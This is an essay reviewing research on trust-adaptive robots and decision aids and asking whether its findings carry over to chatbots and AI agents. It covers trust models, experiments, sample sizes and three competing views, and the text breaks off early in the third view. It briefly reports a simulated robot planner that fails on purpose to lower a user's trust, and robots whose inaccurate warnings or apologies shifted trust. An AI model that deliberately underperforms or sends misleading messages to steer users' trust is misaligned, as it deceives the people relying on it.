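# Whether findings on trust-adaptive robots carry over to language-model assistants and AI agents

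## Trust, reliance and systems that adapt to their users' trust

A trust-adaptive system estimates how much its user trusts it and changes its behaviour in response. Researchers have built such systems mainly as robots and as decision aids, which are programs that give recommendations on one fixed type of question. Language-model assistants answer open-ended requests in ordinary language, and AI agents use tools to carry out many steps on a user's behalf. People using either one are in a different position from people working with a robot, so findings about robots may not carry over.

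In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot arm clear a table together. When the arm moves towards the wine glass, the person can let it continue or pick up the glass themselves. If they let it continue, they see at once whether the glass reaches the tray or breaks.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the UK answers to legal questions, some written by a lawyer and some by a large language model. When the researchers hid the source, participants were more willing to act on the model's answers than on the lawyer's. In one case, a builder with a digger seems about to demolish a neighbour's house without permission. The lawyer's answer starts from section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, and the model's from section 196. A lay reader cannot tell from the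 text which section matters more here, and may never find out.

### Trust and reliance

The usual definition of trust dates from 2004, when Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, described it as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is observable behaviour: accepting a system's advice or letting it act. Lee and See place the two in a chain. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the system, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may simply not have time to switch it on. (The willingness to act that Schneiders and colleagues recorded is an intention, so it sits between trust and reliance.)

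Whether people rely on a system also depends on the stakes. Researchers who study trust in AI often treat trust as one quantity, but *Trust Us*, which tries to reconcile the two most cited definitions, describes it as an attitude that people weigh against perceived risk before they form an intention to rely. In the table-clearing task, a bottle scores 1 point if the robot clears it safely and 0 if the robot drops it. The glass scores 3 points if the robot succeeds and loses 9 if it breaks. Taking over scores 0 for either object. So a person loses nothing by leaving the bottle to the robot, however little they trust it, but can expect to gain points by leaving it the glass only if they think its chance of success is above 75%. Chen and colleagues saw roughly this pattern. Participants with low trust let the robot take bottles but stopped it from taking the glass.

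The same split between trust and reliance appears outside the laboratory, in how people use chatbots. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll of 1,397 US adults in which 51% had used AI tools to research topics that interested them, while 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. So at least three in ten had used AI for research without that level of trust. Use is only a rough measure of reliance, since some of these people presumably check what they read.

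Interviews give a better idea of the motives. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students, who used AI constantly although they distrusted it. They trusted teaching staff but avoided them for fear of looking stupid. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight interviews are enough to show that the pattern exists, but too few to show how common it is.

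Experiments also find this split between trust and reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants who never learned the right answers followed a consistently wrong assistant no less often than an accurate one, although their ratings of the assistant's deceptiveness still varied with its accuracy. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that people may check chatbot answers out of routine, whatever their level of trust. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a system that treats checking as a sign of distrust will underestimate its careful users' trust.

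### Over-reliance, under-reliance and calibration

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice or actions, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, argues that measuring trust cannot replace measuring either, because trust measures do not show whether a person accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice.

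*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) turns the definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance into rates, using only the questions on which the user's own first answer differs from the aid's. Over-reliance is how often the user switches to the aid's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is how often the user does not switch when it is right. The medical doctors in the study accepted 26% of the aid's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. So trust affects reliance, though it does not fully determine it.

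Calculating either rate requires ground truth, a correct answer or real outcome against which to judge the advice. Ground truth exists for a diagnosis drawn from a data set. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer, and for those questions it is unclear what over-reliance would mean.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace an early definition, from 1994, that compared the system's reliability with the user's reliance instead of the user's trust. Under either definition, the aim is a match rather than as much trust or reliance as possible. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much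 Trust is Enough?*, treat the answer "I trust it completely" on their questionnaire as a possible sign of a problem. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) warns that lowering trust also carries a risk, because people may respond by avoiding the system altogether.

Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee good reliance. In the science-question task that Srinivasan and Thomason used, people working alone scored 67%, and the better of two simulated aids was right 71% of the time. A user who knew the aid's accuracy exactly and deferred to it on every question would have perfectly calibrated trust and a higher score. But they would also accept every error the aid made, so their over-reliance rate would be 100%.

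This user doesn't know which answers to doubt. Lee and See use a related term, specificity, for the degree to which trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. Specificity probably matters more for an assistant that drafts a birthday message and then interprets planning law than for a robot arm that only picks things up.

### The adaptation loop

A trust-adaptive system repeatedly estimates the user's trust, predicts how the user will act, chooses a behaviour, observes the result and updates the estimate. Chen and colleagues built a system that does all five. It treats trust as the hidden part of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when part of the situation can't be observed directly.

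The robot starts with a probability for each of seven levels of trust. For each object it could reach for, it calculates how likely the person is to stay put. In the model, trust sets the person's belief *b* that the robot will succeed, and *b* sets the expected score for staying put. For the glass, this score is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*), or 12*b* − 9. An S-shaped curve converts the score into a probability. A person who gives the robot a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass stays put about 5% of the time, and one who gives it a 90% chance does so about 86% of the time.

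The robot next compares whole sequences of actions rather than single moves. Clearing a bottle earns only 1 point, but a success may raise the person's trust and make them less likely to take over when the arm later reaches for the glass. The robot therefore clears the bottles first.

After each move, the estimate changes for two reasons. The first is that the person's choice is evidence about the trust they already had. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that its partner is the doubter or the believer just described. If the partner leaves it the glass, the probability of a believer rises from 50% to about 95%. If the partner holds the same beliefs about bottles and leaves it one, the probability rises only to about 53%, because so little is at stake with a bottle that doubters leave it to the robot too.

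The outcome then changes trust. Chen and colleagues modeled new trust as a multiple of old trust plus a constant and random noise, with different values for each event. They estimated these values from the trust ratings that 222 online participants gave after every step. Successes raised trust, failures lowered it, and taking over left it unchanged or slightly lower.

Trust may add little to the prediction. A rival model that ignored trust fitted the participants' choices only slightly worse (a log-likelihood of −156.40 against −153.37, where higher is better), and the participants varied widely.

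Srinivasan and Thomason used a much simpler version of the loop. Users rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each question, so the decision aid did not have to infer it. After a low rating, the aid added an explanation supporting its next recommendation. After a high rating, it added reasons why the recommendation might be wrong or, in some conditions, a forced pause. Such responses to a trust estimate are called interventions. The aid did not account for how an intervention would change trust later on. The set-up also assumes that user and system both see the correct answer after every question, which rarely happens in everyday chat.

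### Four kinds of system

The loop needs something to observe, and so does the user. What each can observe depends on the kind of system.

| System | What the user sees | What the user decides | When a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | A physical action as it happens | Whether to let it continue or take over | Usually at once |
| Decision aid | A recommendation, often with a confidence score | Whether to keep or change an answer | When someone reveals the correct answer, as experimenters often do |
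| Language-model assistant | Fluent text on almost any subject | What to believe, check or act on | Often after the conversation, or never |
| AI agent | Reports, results and approval prompts, which ask the user to permit a single action | What to delegate, what to permit, when to stop it | Possibly many steps after the error |

Lee and See pointed out that people can observe automation that gathers information without relying on it, but can observe automation that carries out actions only while using it. Distrust of the second kind can therefore sustain itself, because people who don't use the system don't see it succeed, and their trust has no chance to recover. AI agents are of the second kind. Users can read a chatbot's answer before relying on it, though reading it is not enough to tell whether it is right.

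An assistant also has less evidence of its user's trust than a robot does. A robot can detect when its user reaches in to take over. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which concerns how users scrutinise chatbot answers, notes that chat records capture what people write next but show little of their private beliefs and later decisions. If the person with the legal question closes the window, the assistant can't tell whether they then phone the council or do nothing.

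These categories describe the situation in which a system is used, not its underlying technology. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested their method with a real language model, on decision tasks with known answers. Because the model was acting as a decision aid, the result is weaker evidence about open-ended conversation than readers might expect from a test with a language model.

### What it would mean for the findings to carry over

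People who ask whether this research transfers may mean any of three things. The first is the measured benefit, that adapting to trust improves joint results, or reduces over-reliance and under-reliance, compared with the same system without adaptation. The second is the trust model, which describes how events raise or lower trust and how trust affects behaviour. The third is the general method of estimating users' trust and adapting to it, without specifying a particular trust model or adaptation.

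Chen and colleagues expect their method to apply beyond clearing tables, but say that other models can replace the ones they learned when the task changes. They leave it to future work whether a trust model from one task holds for a related one. *ToP-ToM* (2023), a paper on trust-aware robots, describes two models from earlier work, one in which a person with low trust ignores the robot's advice and one in which the person does the opposite. The same planning method can use either model, but a robot that plans with the wrong one will misjudge how the person will respond to its advice.

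Adapting to users' trust can also help without the trust model. Srinivasan and Thomason's aid adapted without forecasting how trust would change, and explanations at moments of low trust might help chatbot users even if their trust doesn't change the way trust in a robot partner does. The model could also be accurate for an assistant without helping its users. Users' trust in it might rise after every success they notice and fall after every failure they notice, just as it did with the robot at the table, while most failures go unnoticed. An accurate forecast of that trust would not be enough for the assistant or the user to identify the wrong answers.

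The method is the easiest of the three to carry over, because a developer can run the loop on a chatbot even if the trust estimate is poor and the intervention does nothing. To show that the trust model holds, researchers would need to measure the same users repeatedly as the assistant succeeds and fails. To show the benefit, they would need a trial that gives some users the adaptive assistant and others the same assistant without adaptation, then compares the quality of their decisions.

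## What trust-adaptive robots and decision aids achieved

Several teams have run trials comparing robots that adapt to their users' trust with robots that don't, and the adaptive robots have mostly done better. Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot is the most complete example because it uses a single model both to estimate the user's trust and to choose actions based on it.

### Trust as a stand-in for the past

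When the robot reaches for the wine glass, its partner's response could depend on everything that has happened so far, including which objects the arm has moved, whether it dropped any, and when the partner took over. A planner can't work with all of that because the number of possible histories grows with every step, and nobody could collect enough data to learn how people behave after each one. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the history with one hidden number, θ, which represents the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7. They assume that θ and the object the robot is reaching for are enough to predict what the person will do. The model therefore makes the same prediction for two people with the same trust about the same object, even if one has just watched a failure and the other has yet to see the arm move.

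The model is linear and Gaussian: if θ is a person's trust before an event, their trust afterwards is αθ + β plus normally distributed noise. Chen and colleagues fitted α and β to people's answers to four questions, including how far they could count on the robot to do its job, and treated the average answer as a noisy measurement of θ. In the fitted model, a success raises trust more when trust is low, and a failure lowers it more when trust is high.

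A second rule connects trust to takeovers. The person's belief that the robot will succeed with an object is *b* = S(γθ + η), where S(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the same S-shaped curve that converts the expected score into a probability of not taking over. The constants γ and η differ between the three kinds of object, which are bottles, a glass and a can of fish, so a person with moderate trust may be confident about a bottle but doubtful about the glass.

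A standard algorithm uses both rules to search for the policy with the highest expected total score. A policy specifies the next object for every combination of objects left on the table and probabilities over the seven trust levels. A move can raise the expected score through the points it earns, what the person's reaction reveals, and how the outcome changes their trust. Trust itself earns no points, so raising it is useful only if it leads to a better score.

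### Why starting with the bottles helps

The scores make the logic easy to check by hand. What follows is an illustration with an invented person, not data.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over | Chance of success above which leaving it to the robot pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | +1 | 0 | 0 | Any |
| Can | +2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Glass | +3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

The last column comes from setting the expected score equal to zero, as with the earlier 75% for the glass. If the person puts the robot's chance of success at *p*, leaving the can to the robot has an expected score of 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4, which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds.

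Suppose someone who maximises their expected score initially thinks the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding with any object. Each success they watch raises that estimate by 6 percentage points, a takeover leaves it unchanged, and the robot never fails. If the robot starts with the glass, the person takes over because 60% is below 75%. They also take over the can, because 60% is below 67%. They score only on the three bottles, for a total of 3 points.

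If the robot starts with the bottles, the person leaves them all to it, and their estimate rises to 78%. That is high enough for them to leave it the can as well. After the can, the estimate is 84%, high enough for the glass. The total is 8 points, the maximum, with an equally capable robot and only the order changed.

People in the fitted model are less decisive than this. When their estimate is exactly 75% for the glass or 67% for the can, they stay put half the time. Even so, when their estimate for the glass rises from 60% to 84%, the chance that they leave it to the robot rises from about 14% to about 75%.

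The bottles-first order helps only if the robot is in fact good with glasses. If it succeeded half the time, a person won over by the bottles would lose 3 points on average by leaving it the glass. So the robot has to know its own ability before it can tell whether more trust would be a good thing. (In simulations with a robot that dropped nine glasses in ten, the planner sometimes had it fail on purpose with the bottles, to make the person more cautious.)

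### The table-clearing experiments

Chen and colleagues compared this robot with a short-sighted one that ignored trust. The short-sighted robot used a model in which a person's belief about each object never changes, so it gained nothing by waiting. It took the objects in order of value, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The adaptive robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last.

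Online, 101 people worked with the adaptive robot and 100 with the short-sighted one, watching videos and choosing whether to take over. With the adaptive robot, people took over 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass, and teams scored more points (p = 0.006, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two robots were equally good). In the laboratory, ten people worked with each version of a real robot arm. Nobody took the can from the adaptive robot, and takeovers of the glass were 71% lower, which corresponds to a drop from seven to two. The scores again differed clearly (p = 0.004). Participants filled in trust questionnaires throughout, but the robot relied only on its own estimate of their trust.

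Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones. People who let the short-sighted robot take the glass at the start saw it succeed at the hardest job first, and their trust jumped. This suggests that the adaptive robot gained its advantage mainly by waiting to reach for the glass until trust had risen, whereas the short-sighted robot reached for it when trust was lowest.

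The robot succeeded at every attempt in both experiments, so every takeover was a mistake. The experiments therefore show a reduction in under-reliance but could not have shown one in over-reliance. They also don't show that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust. A robot that always handled the bottles first, then the can, then the glass would probably have done just as well, since the planner arrived at that order anyway. Chen and colleagues did not test such a robot.

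### Robots that change their route or ask for help

A robot can also earn trust by behaving as its user expects. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023) studied a robot that has a better map of its surroundings than its supervisor does, so its most efficient route can look like a mistake to the supervisor. On three of the four maps in the experiment, the efficient route looked impossible to the participants. The robot could take that route anyway, or take a longer one that made sense on the supervisor's map.

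The 79 participants, mostly engineering and computer science students, supervised the robot for ten rounds. In each round they could watch the robot and stop it if it seemed to go wrong, or leave it alone and label images for extra points. If they left it alone and it failed, they lost 200 points. After each round they rated their trust, and the adaptive robot used these ratings directly instead of inferring trust. It took the expected route at the two lower trust levels and the efficient one at the two higher levels. Trust affected how often participants watched the robot. Zahedi and colleagues estimated that they watched in about 72% of rounds at the lowest trust level and 23% at the highest.

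The researchers gave each robot a combined score for its routes and the time people spent watching it, where lower was better. The adaptive robot averaged 156, and a robot that always took the expected route averaged 3,170. By the last round, people's trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 for the adaptive robot, 0.55 for one that chose routes at random, and 0.39 for one that always took the efficient route.

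The direction of the effect is plausible, but most of the large cost gap seems to come from how the researchers drew one map. Each trust level had its own task. For the task at the highest level, the expected route had a cost of 500 and the efficient one 19, while on the other maps the two routes differed by no more than 9. A robot that always took the expected route therefore incurred a cost of 500 every time a fully trusting person got that task. The statistics are also unreliable, because the reported standard deviations (about 4,045 and 41) are far too large to give the reported test result.

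Zahedi and colleagues excluded everyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these people had not seen enough of its behaviour. The degrees of freedom in their tests imply that 28 of the 42 people in the adaptive and expected-route groups remained. The excluded participants were the ones most willing to leave the robot unwatched, and researchers studying over-reliance would want to keep them in the analysis.

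A robot can also avoid a takeover by asking for help. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that picked objects off grocery shelves. For each object, the robot could try on its own or ask the supervisor to steer the arm by joystick. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a request for help earned 1 and an interruption by the supervisor earned nothing. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones, where obstacles blocked the direct path.

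The researchers first fitted a model to data from 33 students, who each saw 71 attempts. The model has only two trust levels, high and low, and infers them from behaviour. Trust made almost no difference to whether people let the robot proceed with easy objects. With hard objects, they let it proceed 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. Success with an easy object did nothing to restore low trust, but success with a hard one had a 64% chance of restoring it. A request for help with a hard object had an estimated 13% chance of restoring trust, but the standard error is 17 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

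The planner derived a simple rule from this model. The robot never asks for help with an easy object and asks for help with a hard one unless it estimates the probability of high trust to be above about 73%. Mangalindan and colleagues tested the rule on 18 new participants, each of whom also worked with a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the adaptive robot and 69 with the one that ignored trust (p = 0.0007). Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy.

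However, a robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have been almost as sensible a comparison. The researchers estimated that a robot that ignores trust earns 1.02 points per hard object by trying alone and 1.00 by asking for help. By the same figures, a robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have earned about 76 points. Chance may also have widened the gap. At the robot's stated success rates, a supervisor who never interrupted would average about 81 points, so the median of 84 probably includes some good luck.

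### Warnings triggered by over-trust

These robots mostly dealt with people who trusted too little, but *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) studied people who trusted too much. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road with 30 checkpoints and reported whether each stretch had potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather, but its reliability fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. An on-screen indicator showed the drop.

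The system measured trust from people's choices instead of asking them about it. It treated choosing the automatic inspection as a sign that the person rated it above their own ability, and counted the choice as over-trust if the inspection was in fact worse than the person. It gave a warning when over-trust occurred at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two. The rule is easy to apply, but it treats reliance as trust. Manual inspection took about 15 seconds and automatic inspection about 10, so someone in a hurry might choose the automatic one without thinking it better.

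Of 194 people who joined, 78 steered the drone too far off the route to finish in time, which left 116 in five groups. One group got no warnings. The other four each got a different one: a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a speech balloon with the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

In the storm, people without warnings inspected 22% of the stretches themselves, not significantly more than the 15% in good weather, so the reliability indicator had little effect on them. People who saw the written warning inspected 17% in good weather and 63% in the storm. With the other three warnings, people inspected between 37% and 42% in the storm, and none of these rates was significantly higher than without a warning.

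The evidence that inspections improved is weaker. Okamura and Yamada measured sensitivity, or *d′*, which is how well a person and drone together tell damaged road from sound road. Pure guessing scores zero. In the storm, sensitivity was significantly higher with the written warning (0.92) than with no warning (0.38). Accuracy was 72% with the written warning and 60% with none, but it did not differ significantly across the five groups. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, a later paper on the same theme, says the warnings improved team performance, which is true for sensitivity but uncertain for accuracy.

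The study also doesn't show whether the timing of the written message mattered. The people without warnings had a continuous indicator, but nobody saw the message on a fixed schedule or just once when the storm began. Perhaps a written message works better than a continuous indicator no matter when the message appears. The same later paper describes Pred-RC, a system that addresses timing more directly. It predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a confidence message, and compares the two predictions to decide when to show one.

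A robot's messages can also shift people's trust in the wrong direction. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) describes an online search-and-rescue game in which players decided after each round whether to accept a robot's findings before seeing them. One robot earned points in every round, but from the third round on it warned players that it would struggle to identify targets. The number of players who accepted its findings fell from 23 to 13. Another robot lost points in every round but displayed apologies and promises to do better, and the number who accepted its findings rose from 10 to 18. After about two rounds, players ignored the messages. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a message can shift trust whether or not it is accurate. Okamura and Yamada's warnings helped because the system had correct information about when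 the drone had become unreliable.

### Decision aids that adapt to the individual

Most decision aids that adapt to the individual respond to how well the person performs or what sort of person they are, rather than to trust. Srinivasan and Thomason's aid is an exception, since it responds to users' trust ratings.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a tool that learns which form of decision support suits each user. For every new question, one version of Modiste finds the most similar questions the user has already answered and compares the user's error rates with each form of support. It then picks the form with the lowest error rate, with an adjustment that makes it try forms it has rarely used. The calculation doesn't include trust, so Modiste can pick a form of support that the user distrusts but performs best with.

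The researchers tested Modiste on 80 online participants and told them after every question whether their answer and any support they had seen were correct. In one task, 30 people identified animals in 100 pictures, either alone or with the help of a computer model's prediction or a summary of other people's answers. To make each option's usefulness less clear-cut, the researchers corrupted some pictures only for the model and others only for the human annotators. No single form of support was best throughout, and participants made fewer errors with the version of Modiste described above than with any alternative.

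In the other task, 50 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. They could be shown an early OpenAI language model's answer to each question. People did better with Modiste than on their own, but no better on average than people who always saw the model's answer. Modiste did learn some sensible rules, such as hiding the model's mathematics answers from people who were good at mathematics, because the model was weak at it. But for most participants the model was useful in almost every subject, so there was little to gain from choosing when to show its answers.

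Bhatt and colleagues also compared personal adaptation with a good general rule for everybody, which the robot trials did not do. The rule chose the support for each question by a majority vote of ten policies that Modiste had learned from other people. Personal adaptation did better than the rule on the pictures and about as well on the multiple-choice questions. So adapting to individuals helped where the researchers had made sure that different situations called for different support, and added little where one option was usually best.

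*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports much larger experiments. Participants chose the better of two exercise programmes for a fictional person, such as a cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. For each question, the aid could stay silent, give only an explanation, give a recommendation with an explanation, or provide both on request. It chose based on the topic, the participant's knowledge, whether the recommendation was correct, and the participant's "need for cognition", a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers used the answers of 142 earlier participants to learn the best choice for each of 64 combinations of these factors.

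In the first experiment, with 316 people, a version of the aid designed to increase correct answers led to more of them than an aid that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. Participants with a high need for cognition scored 75% with it, compared with 59% for people working alone and 71% for the recommendations themselves. In the second experiment, with 964 people, it also beat an aid that gave only explanations and one that chose its support at random.

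It is less clear that adapting to the person produced this gain, which probably came from adapting to whether the recommendation was correct. The aid used the answer key to determine this, and the best policy was mostly to withhold wrong recommendations and to give correct ones with an explanation. A real aid would not have the answer key, and because there were only two options, identifying a wrong recommendation also identified the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic. They also found that when the aim was accuracy, the best policies for people with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly.

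*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) comes closer to a trust estimate. In that study, how often a person followed wrong recommendations stayed stable throughout the session, but personality questionnaires hardly predicted it. An aid might therefore learn a user's tendency to over-rely during use, but not from a questionnaire beforehand. It would still need to find out which of its recommendations had been wrong.

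### Sample sizes and comparisons

| Study | What the system adapts to | People in the test | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Trust, inferred during the task | 201 online, 20 with a real robot | A robot that takes the most valuable object first |
| Zahedi and colleagues | Trust, as rated by the user | 79 before exclusions, in four groups | Always the expected route, always the efficient route, or a random choice |
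| Mangalindan and colleagues | Trust, inferred during the task | 18, who each tried both robots | A robot that never asks for help |
| Okamura and Yamada | Repeated reliance when the drone is worse than the user | 116, in five groups | No warnings |
| Bhatt and colleagues | The user's error rate with each form of support | 80, in eleven groups | Fixed support, or one rule for everybody |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Need for cognition, knowledge, topic, and whether the aid is right | 316, then 964 | Fixed or random support |

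The studies with systems closest to real robots have small samples, while the larger studies tested systems that don't track trust. A study with ten people per group can detect a big effect but gives only a rough estimate of its size, and some of the groups in Bhatt and colleagues' picture task had just five. Chen and colleagues' online experiment has the best sample size of the trust studies, but its participants watched recorded videos, so no real glass was at risk.

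The robot trials' choice of comparison is a bigger problem than their number of participants. None of them included a robot that followed a good fixed rule, such as always leaving the glass until last or always asking for help with hard objects. Without one, nobody can separate the benefit of knowing a particular user's trust from that of knowing how users behave in general. The trials give reasonable evidence that a robot designed with trust in mind beats one that ignores it, but much weaker evidence that the robot has to estimate each person's trust as it goes along.

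### The conditions these studies share

Six conditions hold in nearly all of these trials, and the methods depend on most of them.

Outcomes are visible and prompt. People at the table see within moments whether the glass breaks, and Mangalindan and colleagues' supervisors follow each attempt on camera. The trust models need this because successes raise trust and failures lower it. The drone study is a partial exception, because participants saw the drone's verdict beside a photograph of the road but never the correct answer. They could still judge the photograph themselves, and when they did so in the storm they were right about 86% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues' participants got feedback only at the end of the session, although the aid had the answer key from the start.

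The person and the robot both know the payoffs. Chen and colleagues told participants the penalty for a broken glass, and the robot planned with the same numbers. They note that such scores may be hard to specify in practice and suggest that a robot could learn them from human demonstrations.

In these studies, the person and the robot each have few actions to choose from. Depending on the study, the person chooses between staying put and taking over, between watching the robot and labeling images, or between inspecting the road and letting the drone do it. The robot chooses among five objects, between two routes, or between two ways to handle a hard item. Having so few options makes the planning manageable and each choice easier to interpret. Bhatt and colleagues point out that their method works only once someone has defined the available forms of support, which may be difficult outside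 an experiment.

Participants in these studies repeat one task, usually in a single sitting of an hour or less. Depending on the study, they clear five objects, supervise ten rounds or answer 60 questions of the same kind. Newer work follows this pattern. In the driving study in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), participants use a steering wheel and pedals to drive alongside one autonomous car in one merging situation.

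The system's ability is mostly stable in these studies. Chen and colleagues assume a robot that neither improves nor gets worse, and Zahedi and colleagues assume one whose map is always correct. Okamura and Yamada deliberately changed the drone's reliability, but only once, and they marked the change with thunder, poor visibility and a falling indicator.

Participants in these studies paid attention, partly because the researchers excluded people who didn't. Chen and colleagues left out participants who failed an attention check. Mangalindan and colleagues excluded six of the 39 people in their first experiment and two of the 20 in their second, for behaviour such as constantly checking their phones. Buçinca and colleagues kept only people who passed an attention check and typically spent more than four seconds on a question. Nobody knows how well the adaptive systems would have worked for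 the excluded people.

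## Three views on whether the results carry over

The relevant researchers seldom address one another's work. Some tested trust-adaptive decision aids, some studied how people respond to chatbots that mislead them, and others surveyed programmers who use AI agents. Each of the three views below therefore combines conclusions from separate papers into one argument, which in places goes further than any single author does.

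### The transfer view: adapting to trust will help here too

The optimistic view follows the conclusions of Srinivasan and Thomason.

1. How much people trust a language model affects how readily they accept its answers. Very high trust leads them to accept wrong answers, and very low trust leads them to reject right ones.
2. Trust changes with experience, so behaviour that suits a user today may not suit them later.
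3. The system can find out roughly how much its user trusts it.
4. It can respond, for example with an explanation or a pause, in ways that make the user consider its answer more carefully.

It follows that an assistant that adapts to trust should help its users decide better than one that doesn't.

The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for questions with known answers. When Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by the user's last trust rating, the correlation between trust and switching to the aid's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. These are correlations between group averages, so they overstate how well a rating predicts one person's next choice. Srinivasan and Thomason use the second premise to object to Bhatt and colleagues' tool, Modiste, which assumes that a user will keep responding to each form of support in the same way. The third premise is the weakest, since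 Srinivasan and Thomason describe estimating trust without users' own ratings as an open problem.

The aid gave reasons for doubt whenever the user's trust was above 8 out of 10, whether or not its recommendation was right. An assistant could do the same without knowing which of its answers are wrong, which makes it more plausible that the results carry over. If users rarely discover errors, their trust may also drift away from the assistant's real ability, and correcting that trust would then be more useful.

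But casting doubt on a correct answer does harm. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust may be harmless if the system is much more accurate than its user. As models improve, this will be the case for more questions, so an assistant that casts doubt on its answers just because trust is high will more often do so when they are correct.

### The conditions view: the results depend on things that chat lacks

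A more sceptical argument starts from the conditions that the robot and decision-aid studies shared.

1. Trust-adaptive systems have mostly succeeded where users could soon judge whether the system was right, and where ratings or behaviour gave a usable sign of their trust.
2. Users of an assistant often never learn whether an answer was right. Without that outcome feedback, their reliance doesn't come to match the assistant's accuracy.
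3. Accepting an answer is a poor sign of trust, because people accept answers for other reasons too.
4. A system that can't read its user's trust doesn't know when to intervene, and a user who gets no feedback can't learn whether the intervention helped.

On this view, the existing results give little reason to expect a benefit in open-ended conversation. They don't rule one out.

The second premise comes from Jones and colleagues, who give several reasons why feedback is scarce. People mostly ask language models about things they don't already know, so mistakes are hard for them to notice. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months to appear, and even then the cause may be unclear. For example, a job application can fail for many reasons besides a poor covering letter. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a decisive answer.

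The main source for the third premise is *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on programming assistants. In it, Baltes, Speith and colleagues criticise studies that measure trust by how often programmers accept generated code. Acceptance also depends on time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake, and many programmers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether that trust was justified.

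Chat has a similar problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* sorts users' replies into accepting, checking and challenging, and counts a reply as accepting if the user simply carries on. It therefore puts a user who looks up the answer elsewhere, finds it correct and moves to the next question in the same category as one who never doubted it.

A crude sign of trust can still be enough if the system has clear information about when it is unreliable, as Okamura and Yamada's drone system did. An assistant rarely has such clear information about whether a single answer is reliable.

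Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a more basic objection. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail as a storm approaches. A decision tool correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. Waiting for the fog to clear or turning back might have been better, but the tool didn't include either option in its comparison.

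Benk and Sokol use a distinction from decision theory between small-world problems, whose options and possible outcomes are known, and large-world problems, where they are not. They argue that trust calibration needs someone who can judge correctness, a stable standard to judge by and a fixed set of options, and that large-world problems often lack all three. Their claim is that researchers have applied calibration to problems it doesn't fit, not that trust is irrelevant.

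This objection doesn't apply to every chatbot request. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula has a small-world problem and can see within seconds whether the formula works. Under the conditions view, findings from decision aids may apply to that request but not to a question about changing careers, even in the same conversation.

### The safeguards view: trust is the wrong thing to adjust

Much of the work on AI agents points to a different conclusion.

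1. The aim is for people to use good work and catch bad work. Raising or lowering their trust across the board achieves neither.
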